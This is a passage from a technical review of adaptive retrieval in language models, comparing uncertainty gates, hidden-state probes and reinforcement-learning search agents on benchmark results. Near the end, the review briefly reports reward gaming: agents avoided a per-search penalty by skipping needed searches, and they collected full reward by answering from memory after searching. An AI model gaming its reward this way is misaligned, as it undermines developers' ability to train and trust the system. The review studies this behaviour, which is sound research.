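At $\theta = 0$ the system never retrieves during writing, and at $\theta = 1$ it retrieves for every sentence. Using the draft as the search query can carry its mistakes into the search. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania instead of the University of Delaware. FLARE therefore removes the low-probability words from the query, or has a model turn them into a question such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

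Because a single token below the threshold is enough to trigger retrieval, longer sentences trigger it more often. If each token independently had a 2% chance of falling below the threshold, a 20-token sentence would trigger retrieval 33% of the time and a 40-token sentence 55% of the time.

DRAGIN also monitors tokens as the model writes, but ignores common words such as "the" and "in". According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), DRAGIN combines each token's uncertainty with attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on one token when processing others. It also uses attention to choose words for the search query from anywhere in the text so far.

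Rowen retrieves when a score measuring inconsistency between answers passes a threshold. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions. One compares the model's answers to the same question asked in several wordings in English and Chinese, another compares the model's answers with those of a second model, and a hybrid adds the two scores.

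SeaKR, by Yao, Qi and colleagues, calculates an uncertainty score from the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It retrieves when the score is high, then ranks the retrieved passages by how much each one lowers the model's uncertainty.

Adaptive-RAG, the classifier from the first section, uses none of these signals. It predicts from the question whether to skip retrieval, retrieve once, or retrieve repeatedly. Its training labels come from running all three strategies on each question and recording the one that gave the right answer with the fewest retrievals. Some missing labels were filled in by assuming that questions from datasets designed to require several facts need repeated retrieval.

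### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

The original tests of these systems used different models and question sets. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 methods (8 recent retrieval systems and 27 general uncertainty scores) under more uniform conditions. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and a keyword retriever that searched Wikipedia. Each of the six question sets had 500 questions. Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA mostly ask for one fact, while 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several.

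Small classifiers were trained on separate questions to predict from each uncertainty score whether the model would answer correctly from memory. If the prediction was no, the system retrieved once. The table shows answer containment, with the average number of retrievals per question in brackets.

| Question set | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Maximum-entropy gate | DRAGIN | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
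| Natural Questions | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.506 (0.73) | 0.480 (2.24) | 0.608 (0.55) |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.312 (1.00) | 0.298 (2.14) | 0.360 (0.82) |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.650 (0.22) | 0.666 (2.06) | 0.736 (0.36) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.376 (0.95) | 0.456 (2.92) | 0.500 (0.68) |
| HotpotQA | 0.286 | 0.410 | 0.414 (0.99) | 0.430 (2.56) | 0.460 (0.71) |
| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.100 (1.00) | 0.134 (3.15) | 0.164 (0.89) |

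On TriviaQA, the maximum-entropy gate gave 7 more right answers in 500 than never retrieving and 20 more than always retrieving, and it retrieved for only 22% of questions. Random retrieval at that rate would have scored about 0.630, so the gate selected questions better than chance. But each accuracy score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the 1.4-point lead over never retrieving is weak evidence of an improvement. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also reported only the best of five types of classifier for each uncertainty score, which probably makes the gates look slightly better than they are.

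On HotpotQA, the same gate retrieved 0.99 times per question. It also retrieved for nearly every question on SQuAD and MuSiQue. The classifier learned to do this where the model was usually wrong from memory. Retrieving nearly every time is close to the best simple policy on HotpotQA and SQuAD, but finding that policy is only weak evidence that the gate works well.

The Ideal column gives the score of a gate that retrieves exactly when the model is wrong from memory, which is the best possible score in hindsight for a single retrieval. On TriviaQA, the Ideal score implies that retrieval corrected 10.0% of answers and turned 12.6% from right to wrong. A perfect gate could therefore have scored 10 points higher than never retrieving, while the maximum-entropy gate scored 1.4 points higher. Part of the remaining gap may be luck, as with other scores chosen in hindsight.

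### How well the scores identify need

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each method distinguished questions the model could answer from memory from those it couldn't, mainly using AUC. An AUC of 0.71 means that for a randomly chosen pair of questions, one the model gets wrong from memory and one it gets right, the uncertainty score is higher for the wrong one 71% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

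| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
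| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Rowen (hybrid) | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The simple scores were moderately informative on every question set, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.74. SeaKR did best on questions about one fact but poorly on the others. Its AUC of 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA means it tended to assign higher uncertainty to questions the model got right.

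P(True), one of the 27 scores, asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True". It was among the worst methods, with an average AUC rank third from the bottom. The gate built on it never retrieved on TriviaQA and always retrieved on Natural Questions, so it did not distinguish between questions within either dataset. Stated confidence may still be a useful signal for stronger models, since GPT-4 did much better than small models on the RetrievalQA questions.

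### Good answers with a nearly random gate

DRAGIN had the highest score of any real system on TriviaQA, 0.666, with an AUC of only 0.52. This is possible because a system's score depends on more than its gate. Using the covariance from the section on costs, one can write it as

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{never}} + r\,(s_{\text{always}} - s_{\text{never}}) + \mathrm{Cov}(g, \Delta),$$

where $r$ is the share of questions on which the system retrieves. Skill in choosing questions affects only the last term. A system with no such skill can still score well if its way of retrieving gives a high $s_{\text{always}}$.

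DRAGIN seems to be an extreme case. On TriviaQA, it wrongly treated the model as lacking the answer on 64% of all questions, the same share that the model could answer from memory. A system that retrieves at least once for every question would produce this result. If DRAGIN does this, $r$ is 1 and the covariance is exactly zero.

Its advantage over a single retrieval must then come from how it retrieves and answers. It retrieved 2.06 times per TriviaQA question, built its queries from the text it was writing, and used its own prompts. Repeated retrieval matters most when a question requires several facts, because the system may need one fact to search for the next. IRCoT, an older system that retrieves after each reasoning step without measuring uncertainty, scored 0.438 on HotpotQA, slightly above DRAGIN's 0.430.

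The lead on TriviaQA also depends on the scoring method. Under exact match, DRAGIN scored 0.584, below both the maximum-entropy gate (0.598) and never retrieving (0.592). Rowen's hybrid version scored 0.656 on TriviaQA under answer containment but only 0.022 under exact match, presumably because it wrote long answers that happened to include the right one.

Across methods, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found no correlation between AUC and answer accuracy (−0.02). Among the 27 uncertainty scores, which shared the same prompts and retrieval procedure, rankings by AUC and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.65. A better signal therefore tends to improve accuracy when everything else stays the same, but high accuracy alone is poor evidence that a system knows when to retrieve.

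The more complex systems also call the language model more often. On TriviaQA, the maximum-entropy gate made 1.2 calls per question, DRAGIN 4.1, SeaKR 14.6 and the hybrid version of Rowen 53.4. Skipping a search saves little computation if the system has to run the model dozens of times to decide.

### Thresholds and new kinds of questions

A good uncertainty signal is of little use if its threshold is badly set. SeaKR had the highest AUC on TriviaQA, 0.78, but it retrieved once for every question on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had kept the threshold from the original SeaKR paper. A threshold suited to Llama-3.1-8B might have avoided many of these retrievals.

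Small changes to the retrieval threshold can have large effects on how often a model retrieves and how accurate it is. Zhang and colleagues tested Self-RAG, which retrieves when the probability of its special retrieval marker passes a threshold. On their 1,271 questions that needed retrieval, it retrieved every time at a threshold of 0.25, 23% of the time at 0.5 and never at 0.75. Its accuracy at those thresholds was 31.9%, 10.6% and 6.0%, respectively.

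Developers can tune a threshold on sample questions, but users may ask different ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained each gate on one question set and tested it on the others. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its original value. In some cases the gates became much less accurate at detecting whether the model knew the answer, and they often triggered more retrieval.

The results for EigValLaplacian show why answer accuracy can hide a gate's poor judgement on a dataset it wasn't trained on. A gate trained on SQuAD learned to retrieve almost always. On TriviaQA, it was 47% less accurate than a gate trained there at judging whether the model could answer without retrieval, but the resulting answers were only 4.7% less accurate, because always retrieving does little harm on TriviaQA. A gate trained on TriviaQA learned that the model can usually answer without retrieval. On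 SQuAD, where it usually can't, answer accuracy fell by 28%, from 0.314 to about 0.23.

*QuCo-RAG* (2025) argues that thresholds on a model's internal uncertainty have no clear meaning, and proposes counting words in the model's training text instead. The system retrieves if the question names something that rarely appears in that text, or if the model's draft links two names that never appear together there. This could catch false statements the model makes confidently. But the method requires access to the training text, which most commercial developers don't publish, and a count can't show that a well-documented fact has since changed.

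### Better retrieval and larger models

The keyword retriever in these experiments was so weak that always retrieving was a poor choice on TriviaQA. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested gates with web passages, on 1,659 factual questions from users of a commercial system built by MTS AI. They rated the usefulness of each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column again uses the formula for random searching.

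| Gate | Usefulness | Share retrieved | Random at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.442 | 0% | |
| Maximum entropy | 0.488 | 11% | 0.474 |
| Mean entropy | 0.601 | 42% | 0.565 |
| SAR | 0.728 | 91% | 0.710 |
| Always retrieve | 0.736 | 100% | |
| Ideal | 0.743 | 48% | |

Better retrieval left gates almost no room to improve the score. Even the ideal gate scored only 0.7 points higher than always retrieving, though it skipped about half of the searches. The real gates beat random retrieval by 1 to 4 points, but none could skip many searches without losing many points. SAR skipped 9% of searches and lost 0.8 points, while mean entropy skipped 58% and lost 13.5.

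A second limit is that the main comparison used only one model, which has 8 billion weights and was released in 2024. The possible gain from a gate can be greater with a larger model (see the section on costs), but the larger model's uncertainty scores may be more or less informative. Confidence gates also fell well short of the possible gain in experiments by Dong and colleagues, which included a model four times as large.

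## What hidden states show about the decision

The scores in the previous section mostly come from a model's output, either its token probabilities or the answers it writes. Anyone who runs an open model can also read its hidden states. These are often better than the model's own searches or statements at predicting whether it can answer a question. It is less clear whether the model uses this information when it decides to search.

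### How a linear probe works

A model computes a hidden state for every token at each of its layers. In Llama-3-8B, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one such list, $h$, and calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight from $w$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total to a probability. Researchers leave the model unchanged and fit $w$ and $b$ on questions with known labels, such as whether the model can answer them, then test the probe on other questions. Moving the hidden state in the direction of $w$ raises the probe's estimate.

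### How often searches match need

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used probes to study why models search at the wrong times. The study tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, and if any of the ten answers was wrong, the model was counted as needing to search for that question. Each model then answered the questions again with a search tool available.

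The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows the mismatch if the model had never searched.

| Model | Needed, searched | Needed, not searched | Not needed, searched | Total mismatch | Mismatch with no searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
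| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.1% | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

All four models would have matched their needs better by never searching. Their searches were still related to need. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, searched on 43% of the questions where it needed to and 21% of the others. But the others were far more common, so even a modest rate of needless searching produced many mismatches. The measure also counts a needless search the same as a missed one, as do the macro-F1 scores in Kim's study.

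The definition of need is strict. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly would fail at least once in ten attempts, and so count as needing a search, about 40% of the time, though a search could add at most 5 points to its accuracy on that question. The average share of questions on which models counted as needing a search rose from 22.5% with five attempts to 28.2% with ten and 31.4% with fifteen.

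Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator as the tool and found a mismatch of 26.5% to 54.0%. Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of problems and failed to use it when needed on only 3.5%. On TruthfulQA, however, it skipped needed searches more often than it ran unnecessary ones, so a general tendency to overuse or underuse tools can't explain its errors.

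### Separate signals for need and action

For each model, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call the tool. They tried every layer and each of the last 20 tokens of the question. They scored the probes by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. They considered 0.3 to 0.5 moderate to good.

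The action probes scored at least 0.4 across most layers and tokens in nearly every model. The need probes reached that level across many layers and tokens on arithmetic, but on TruthfulQA they did so mainly in the two Llama models, in the middle and later layers near the end of the question. The models' actual searches on TruthfulQA correlated with need at only 0.06 to 0.23, according to the published counts. The best need probes therefore predicted need better than the models' own decisions did, though picking the best of several hundred positions makes a probe look somewhat better than it is.

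Asking the models directly worked no better. When Cheng and colleagues first asked the models to say yes or no to whether a tool was necessary, Llama-3.1-8B said "no" for every TruthfulQA question and then never searched. For the other three models, the correlation between their yes-or-no answers and need was between −0.04 and 0.19. On 21–35% of the questions, asking also changed whether the models searched, so a test that asks about need may not reflect how a model behaves in ordinary use.

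If models searched because of an internal signal of need, the need and action probes might be expected to point in similar directions. Cheng and colleagues measured this with the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_{\text{need}} \cdot w_{\text{action}}}{\lVert w_{\text{need}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{action}}\rVert}.$$

The cosine between two probes is 1 if their directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The probes partly lined up in some middle layers, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. But they were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token, where the model determines what to write next. They were also nearly perpendicular in Llama-3.1-70B, with a cosine of 0.03 on TruthfulQA at the last token and layer.

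This is weaker evidence of a disconnect than it sounds. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically within about 0.02 of zero. The training set also has only about 570 questions from TruthfulQA, so many different sets of weights would fit the need labels equally well. Even two need probes trained on different questions might therefore point in different directions, and comparing them would show how much of the angle is due to noise. Perpendicular directions can also carry related signals if hidden states that lie far along one tend to lie far along the other.

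### Where the errors arise

Cheng and colleagues then traced each question through three stages: whether the model needed the tool, whether the probe detected that need, and whether the model called the tool. They treated the probe's prediction, based on the last layer's hidden state at the last token, as the model's internal assessment. In most mismatches, the probe was right but the model acted otherwise, which the researchers call the knowing-doing gap. The gap wasn't limited to borderline cases, since it appeared even when the probe gave a probability close to 0 or 1.

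The natural fix is to use the probe's prediction to control tool calls. On questions held out from training, the software forced a tool call when the probe predicted a need for one and blocked it otherwise.

| Model and task | Mismatch before | Mismatch after | Errors that must arise between signal and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | at least 10.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | at least 12.8 points |
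| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | at least 32.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | at least 23.1 points |

The last column is a check on the tracing, because every mismatch that remains after the repair is an error by the probe. If the repair used the same probe as the tracing, probe errors can explain at most 19.9 of Qwen3-8B's original 30.5 points of mismatch on TruthfulQA, and at least 10.6 must arise between signal and action. This minimum is more than half of the errors on arithmetic but less than half on TruthfulQA, so the repair results don't confirm that most TruthfulQA errors arise at that step. The tracing also appears to include questions used to train the probe, which would overstate the probe's accuracy and attribute too many errors to the later step.

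The probe's improvement is also smaller when measured against a model that never searches. If the held-out questions resemble the full set, never searching would give a mismatch of about 26% for Qwen3-8B and 28% for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe lowers these by roughly 6 and 12 percentage points.

None of these figures measures answer accuracy, so the benefit of the forced searches is unknown. On TruthfulQA, a search might return a page that repeats the misconception.

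### Predicting need and benefit

For each of their six open models, Wu and colleagues trained two small neural networks on the final layer's hidden state at the last token. One predicted whether the model needed to search, and the other predicted whether searching would improve the answer. For most models, the first network was more accurate than the model's own statement of need.

The table gives the AUC of both estimators on the three search tasks described in the section on paired experiments.

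| Model | Entity: need | Entity: benefit | InVivoQuery: need | InVivoQuery: benefit | BFCL: need | BFCL: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
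| Llama3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

On the two open-ended tasks, the benefit estimator was often barely better than guessing. Wu and colleagues explain that need depends only on the model and the question, while benefit also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. Telling the estimator about the search tool didn't consistently help. Benefit was easier to predict on BFCL's short factual questions. This may be because a model can't benefit from searching on a question it already gets right, so a strong signal of need also helps predict benefit.

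Good ranking did not always lead to good decisions. On BFCL, the benefit estimator for Qwen3-30B-IT had an AUC of 0.76 when given a description of the tool, but it chose search for only 5% of questions. This gave a score of 0.34, whereas always searching would have scored 0.74.

### Spending a limited number of searches

Wu and colleagues also used the need estimator to allocate a limited number of searches to the questions with the highest estimated need. The table compares this allocation with the model's own choices on the Entity task. The random-searching columns use the formula from the section on paired experiments.

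| Model | 20% budget: own choice | Need estimator | Random | 40% budget: own choice | Need estimator | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
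| Llama3.2-3B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The estimator beat the model's own choices in five of six cases at the 20% budget. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which already chose its searches well. At the 40% budget, the estimator tied with GPT-OSS-120B's own choices, although the model used only 30% of its possible searches and the estimator used 40%.

For Mistral, the estimator did no better than random searching, which fits its AUC of 0.55. Mistral never searched on this task by itself, so the estimator's apparent gain came entirely from adding searches. For the other five models, the estimator beat random searching by 3 to 5 points at the 40% budget, so it picked out questions where search was more useful.

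Part of this advantage comes from ranking all 500 questions before using any searches, which the models themselves couldn't do. An assistant serving live users couldn't either, so its estimator would need a threshold instead of a ranking.

Using predicted need to decide when to search can lower accuracy if searching often makes answers worse. On InVivoQuery without a budget, the estimator had GPT-OSS-120B search on 68% of questions. The model scored 0.50, compared with 0.57 when it made its own choices and 0.53 when it never searched.

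### Adjusting or replacing the model's own verdict

Hidden states can also help correct a model's statement about whether it needs a tool. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, call their method MeCo. It works as follows:

1. The researchers prompt the model to show either strong or weak awareness of its own limits, and record its hidden states under each prompt.
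2. They find the main direction along which the two sets of hidden states differ. This direction serves as the probe.
3. For a new question, the model states "yes" or "no" to needing a tool, and the probe scores the hidden state at that word.
4. Separate thresholds for "yes" and "no", fitted on labelled examples, determine whether to trust the statement or reverse it.

On a set of 150 questions about recent news and 150 about well-known facts, MeCo's probe raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B's retrieval decisions from 63% to 76%, but a tuned threshold on the probability of "yes" reached 75% without a probe. Mistral-7B scored 84% with its plain statement, 84% with the threshold and 86% with MeCo. With at most 300 test questions, leads of one and two points over the threshold are weak evidence that the probe helps. MeCo had a larger advantage on some tests with other tools, such as one where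 Llama-3-8B scored 74% with MeCo and 63% with the threshold.

Li and colleagues gave each question the same label for every model. They suggest that GPT-4-turbo scored slightly below GPT-3.5-turbo because it had more recent knowledge and so retrieved less often. The test may therefore have penalised a model for correctly relying on its memory. It also didn't measure whether better decisions led to better answers.

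Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, developed a score that requires no training. They ask the model to state whether it can answer a question, but don't let it write anything. Instead, they use the model's own output layer to convert the hidden states at several layers and tokens into probabilities of "yes". Their score, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average:

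$$\text{IC} = \sum_{n}\sum_{l} w_{n,l}\,P(\text{yes} \mid h_{n,l}),$$

where $n$ is the token and $l$ the layer. The weights are highest at the last token and last layer.

On TriviaQA, the AUC for predicting whether the model would answer correctly was 0.65 for a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model, 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-14B. On science questions it was 0.58 to 0.63. For Llama on TriviaQA, using only the last token and layer lowered the AUC to 0.55, so earlier hidden states contained information that was largely missing from the final yes-or-no probability. For Phi, this restriction made almost no difference.

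The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. On mathematics problems with the Qwen model, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that first generate an answer took about 10 to 181 seconds. Its AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for those methods. It would save less time on short factual answers, but it avoids generating the trial answer that slowed the gates tested by Dong and colleagues. SeaKR, described in the previous section, also uses hidden states but made many more calls to the model.

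Chen and colleagues used the score to control retrieval for Phi on TriviaQA and found that, at some thresholds, they could skip part of the retrieval without lowering accuracy. They acknowledge that the score is less accurate overall than methods that examine an answer. It also requires access to hidden states, which most commercial services don't give developers.

### Whether the model "knows" it needs to search

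A probe learns whatever pattern in the hidden states predicts its label, even if that pattern plays no part in the model's decisions. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that the model knows what the probe predicts. To show that a signal affects the model's decisions, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

Cheng and colleagues showed that the action direction affects whether a model searches. They took TruthfulQA questions on which the models had made the wrong choice about searching, and moved the hidden states along this direction. This made Llama-3.1-8B search in 98% of the cases where it had missed a needed search, and stopped 99% of its needless searches. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 66% and 97%.

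They didn't run this test on the need direction, arguing that no output faithfully shows a model's internal assessment. They describe the need result as correlational. But the test could still be informative. If moving the hidden state along the need direction changed how often the model searched, that would suggest the signal influences the decision. If the search rate stayed the same, the model might not use the information the probe found.

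*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses linear probes to detect a model's decision about calling a tool before its visible reasoning begins, then suppresses or adds the signal to test its effect. The paper raises the possibility that the written reasoning justifies a choice the model has already made. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds that the surrounding prompt creates a default tendency to call a tool, which the meaning of the request can suppress. If search works the same way, a request that looks easy to answer from memory could suppress a search that the model needs.

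A probe may also detect features of the question instead of the model's knowledge. In arithmetic, difficulty is often visible in the problem itself. For almost any model, 21 + 59 is easier than 867 × 671. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why need was easier to detect in arithmetic than on factual questions, where difficulty is harder to see from the wording. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96 for predicting whether a tool is necessary, but a probe could achieve some of that performance by recognising difficult tasks.

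In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well the question alone predicts whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. To predict this, they trained one classifier on Llama's hidden states and another on the output of a much smaller model that saw only the question. They then repeated the test with yes-or-no and similar questions removed, with different subjects for training and testing, and with both changes.

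| Question set | Question only | Hidden states | Question only, with controls | Hidden states, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Much of the apparent success came from the type or subject of the question. With controls, the hidden states kept an advantage of 7 to 18 points, which suggests that they also contain information specific to the model. But the small model may not have captured other clues in the question, such as how well known its subject is, so the advantage may overstate how much information the hidden states contain about Llama's own knowledge.

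Wu and colleagues' Entity task allows a similar comparison with actual searches. Its prompts differ only in the name they ask about, so their wording gives few clues about when to search. When a classifier that read only the prompt made the decision, GPT-OSS-120B searched for 348 of the 500 names and scored 0.71, about the same as with random searching. With the hidden-state estimator, it made 351 searches and scored 0.78. The prompt-only classifier had few training examples, but the gap suggests that hidden states help identify which names the model needs to look up, whether or not the model itself uses that information.

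## Training models to decide, and the errors of search agents

A developer who can read a model's hidden states can use them to overrule its searches. Alternatively, the developer can train the model to search at better times. The main difficulty in training is marking each decision as right or wrong. The earliest well-known system used labels from another model. Most later systems score only the final answer, which gives little evidence of whether a search was necessary.

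### Labels from a stronger model

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to write markers that control its own retrieval. Before each sentence, one marker determines whether the system fetches passages. Others rate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence and how useful the answer is. The labels came from GPT-4, in four steps:

1. GPT-4 read sample instructions and judged whether documents from the web would help produce a better response. The researchers collected 4,000 to 20,000 labels for each kind of marker.
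2. A smaller "critic" model learned to imitate these judgements. It agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of marker.
3. The critic added markers to a large set of example answers, and a retriever supplied passages wherever a marker called for them.
4. The final model learned to reproduce the answers and markers by ordinary next-word prediction.

None of these steps tests whether the final model can answer without retrieval. The labels reflect GPT-4's judgment, so 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models would learn from the same labels even though the larger one presumably knows more. If GPT-4 considers a fact too well known to look up, a small model learns not to look it up, whether or not it knows the fact. Adjusting the marker's threshold changes how often the model retrieves, but not which questions it ranks as most in need of retrieval.

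Asai and colleagues also wanted answers that cite their sources. Retrieval can supply those sources even when the model could answer correctly without them.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a label for each decision. The model attempts a question and receives a reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-reward attempts more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train search agents, which are models that alternate between reasoning and searching before they answer. Whenever the model writes a search query, the software adds three Wikipedia passages to the text and the model continues. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, however many searches the model ran.

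Training a model to decide when to search improved its accuracy. Across seven question sets, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1% after this training. It scored 30.4% with a single retrieval and no training, and 27.6% with the same kind of training but no search tool.

The reward says little about individual searches, though. In GRPO, a common form of this training, the model makes several attempts at the same question. The credit for attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

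$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose a model attempts an easy question eight times, searches in four of the attempts and answers correctly in seven. The seven correct attempts get the same credit, whether or not they included a search. If all eight are correct, none gets any credit and the model learns nothing from the question. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-G1* that an agent can also search, then answer from memory and still receive the full reward.

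The reward encourages the model to search when it can answer correctly only with search, and to rely on memory when searching would make its answer wrong. But it does not penalise searches that make no difference to whether the answer is correct. Search usually turns a small model's wrong answer into a right one much more often than the reverse, so the reward pushes small models towards searching overall.

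### Search becomes the default

*SAAS* tracked how an agent's use of search changed during training on final answers alone. By step 50, the agent searched in nearly every attempt. The share of searches it ran after it already had enough evidence rose throughout training, to about 50%. Meanwhile, the share of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

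Similar training doesn't always increase the number of searches. *To Search or Not to Search* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training. On Natural Questions, the 7B model went from 1.1 searches per question to 2.0, and its exact-match score rose from 17% to 38%. The 14B model went from 1.7 searches to 1.0, and its score rose from 26% to 44%. The rate of needless searches rose for both, from 13% to 33% for the 7B model and from 19% to 32% for the 14B. An agent that searches less can still have a higher rate of needless searches, because it has become better at answering from the information it already has.

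For models this small, searching by default mostly wastes time and money rather than causing wrong answers. In the *SAAS* tests, the untrained 7B model answered only 29% of questions correctly from memory, so it had few right answers that a bad search result could spoil.

*SAAS* tested the obvious remedy, a fixed penalty for each search. Accuracy fell below that of the agent trained on answers alone, and training collapsed at around step 250. The agent had learned to avoid the penalty by skipping searches it needed.

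### Errors at each step

*Search Wisely* applied the step-by-step measures described in the first section to Search-R1 and a similar agent, R1-Searcher, both based on the 7B Qwen2.5 model. It tested them on four sets of questions that require several facts.

By these measures, 20.2% of R1-Searcher's searches and 27.7% of Search-R1's were unnecessary. These searches weren't all for information the model had already memorized, because passages from the agent's earlier steps could also contain the answer.

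Of the steps without a search, 63% were wrong for R1-Searcher and 34% for Search-R1. The paper counts all of these as missed searches, including errors of reasoning. For example, an agent might find that one director was born in 1928 and another in 1931, then conclude that the second is older. This would count as a missed search, although the agent already had both facts. The figures don't show how many of the errors were of this kind.

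The two rates also don't show which error is more common overall, because the first is a share of searches and the second is a share of steps without a search.

### Rewarding confident searches

*Search Wisely* also proposes a remedy based on the agent's confidence in an attempt, measured as the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its search queries. When the researchers grouped attempts by this score, the more confident group was more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. They therefore changed the reward so that a correct attempt that includes a search earns 1 only if its confidence is above 0.4. A correct attempt without a search still earns 1.

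They continued training a 3B Search-R1 model with this reward and, for comparison, with the original one.

| | Original reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that were needless | 21.1% | 19.9% |
| Steps without a search that were wrong | 42.0% | 34.7% |
| Average exact match, seven question sets | 0.309 | 0.344 |

The 3.5-point gain in exact match is useful, but it's hard to attribute to better decisions about when to search, because needless searches hardly fell and the larger improvement is in the measure that includes reasoning errors. The confidence score also mainly measures how sure the model is about the wording of its query. In the paper's example, the improved agent copies the question almost word for word into the search box, with a confidence of 0.99. That may be a good habit, but the agent can do it without judging whether it already knows the answer.

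The reward also works only in a second stage of training. When the researchers used it from the start, the model did not learn to search effectively.

### Rewards based on what the agent could have done

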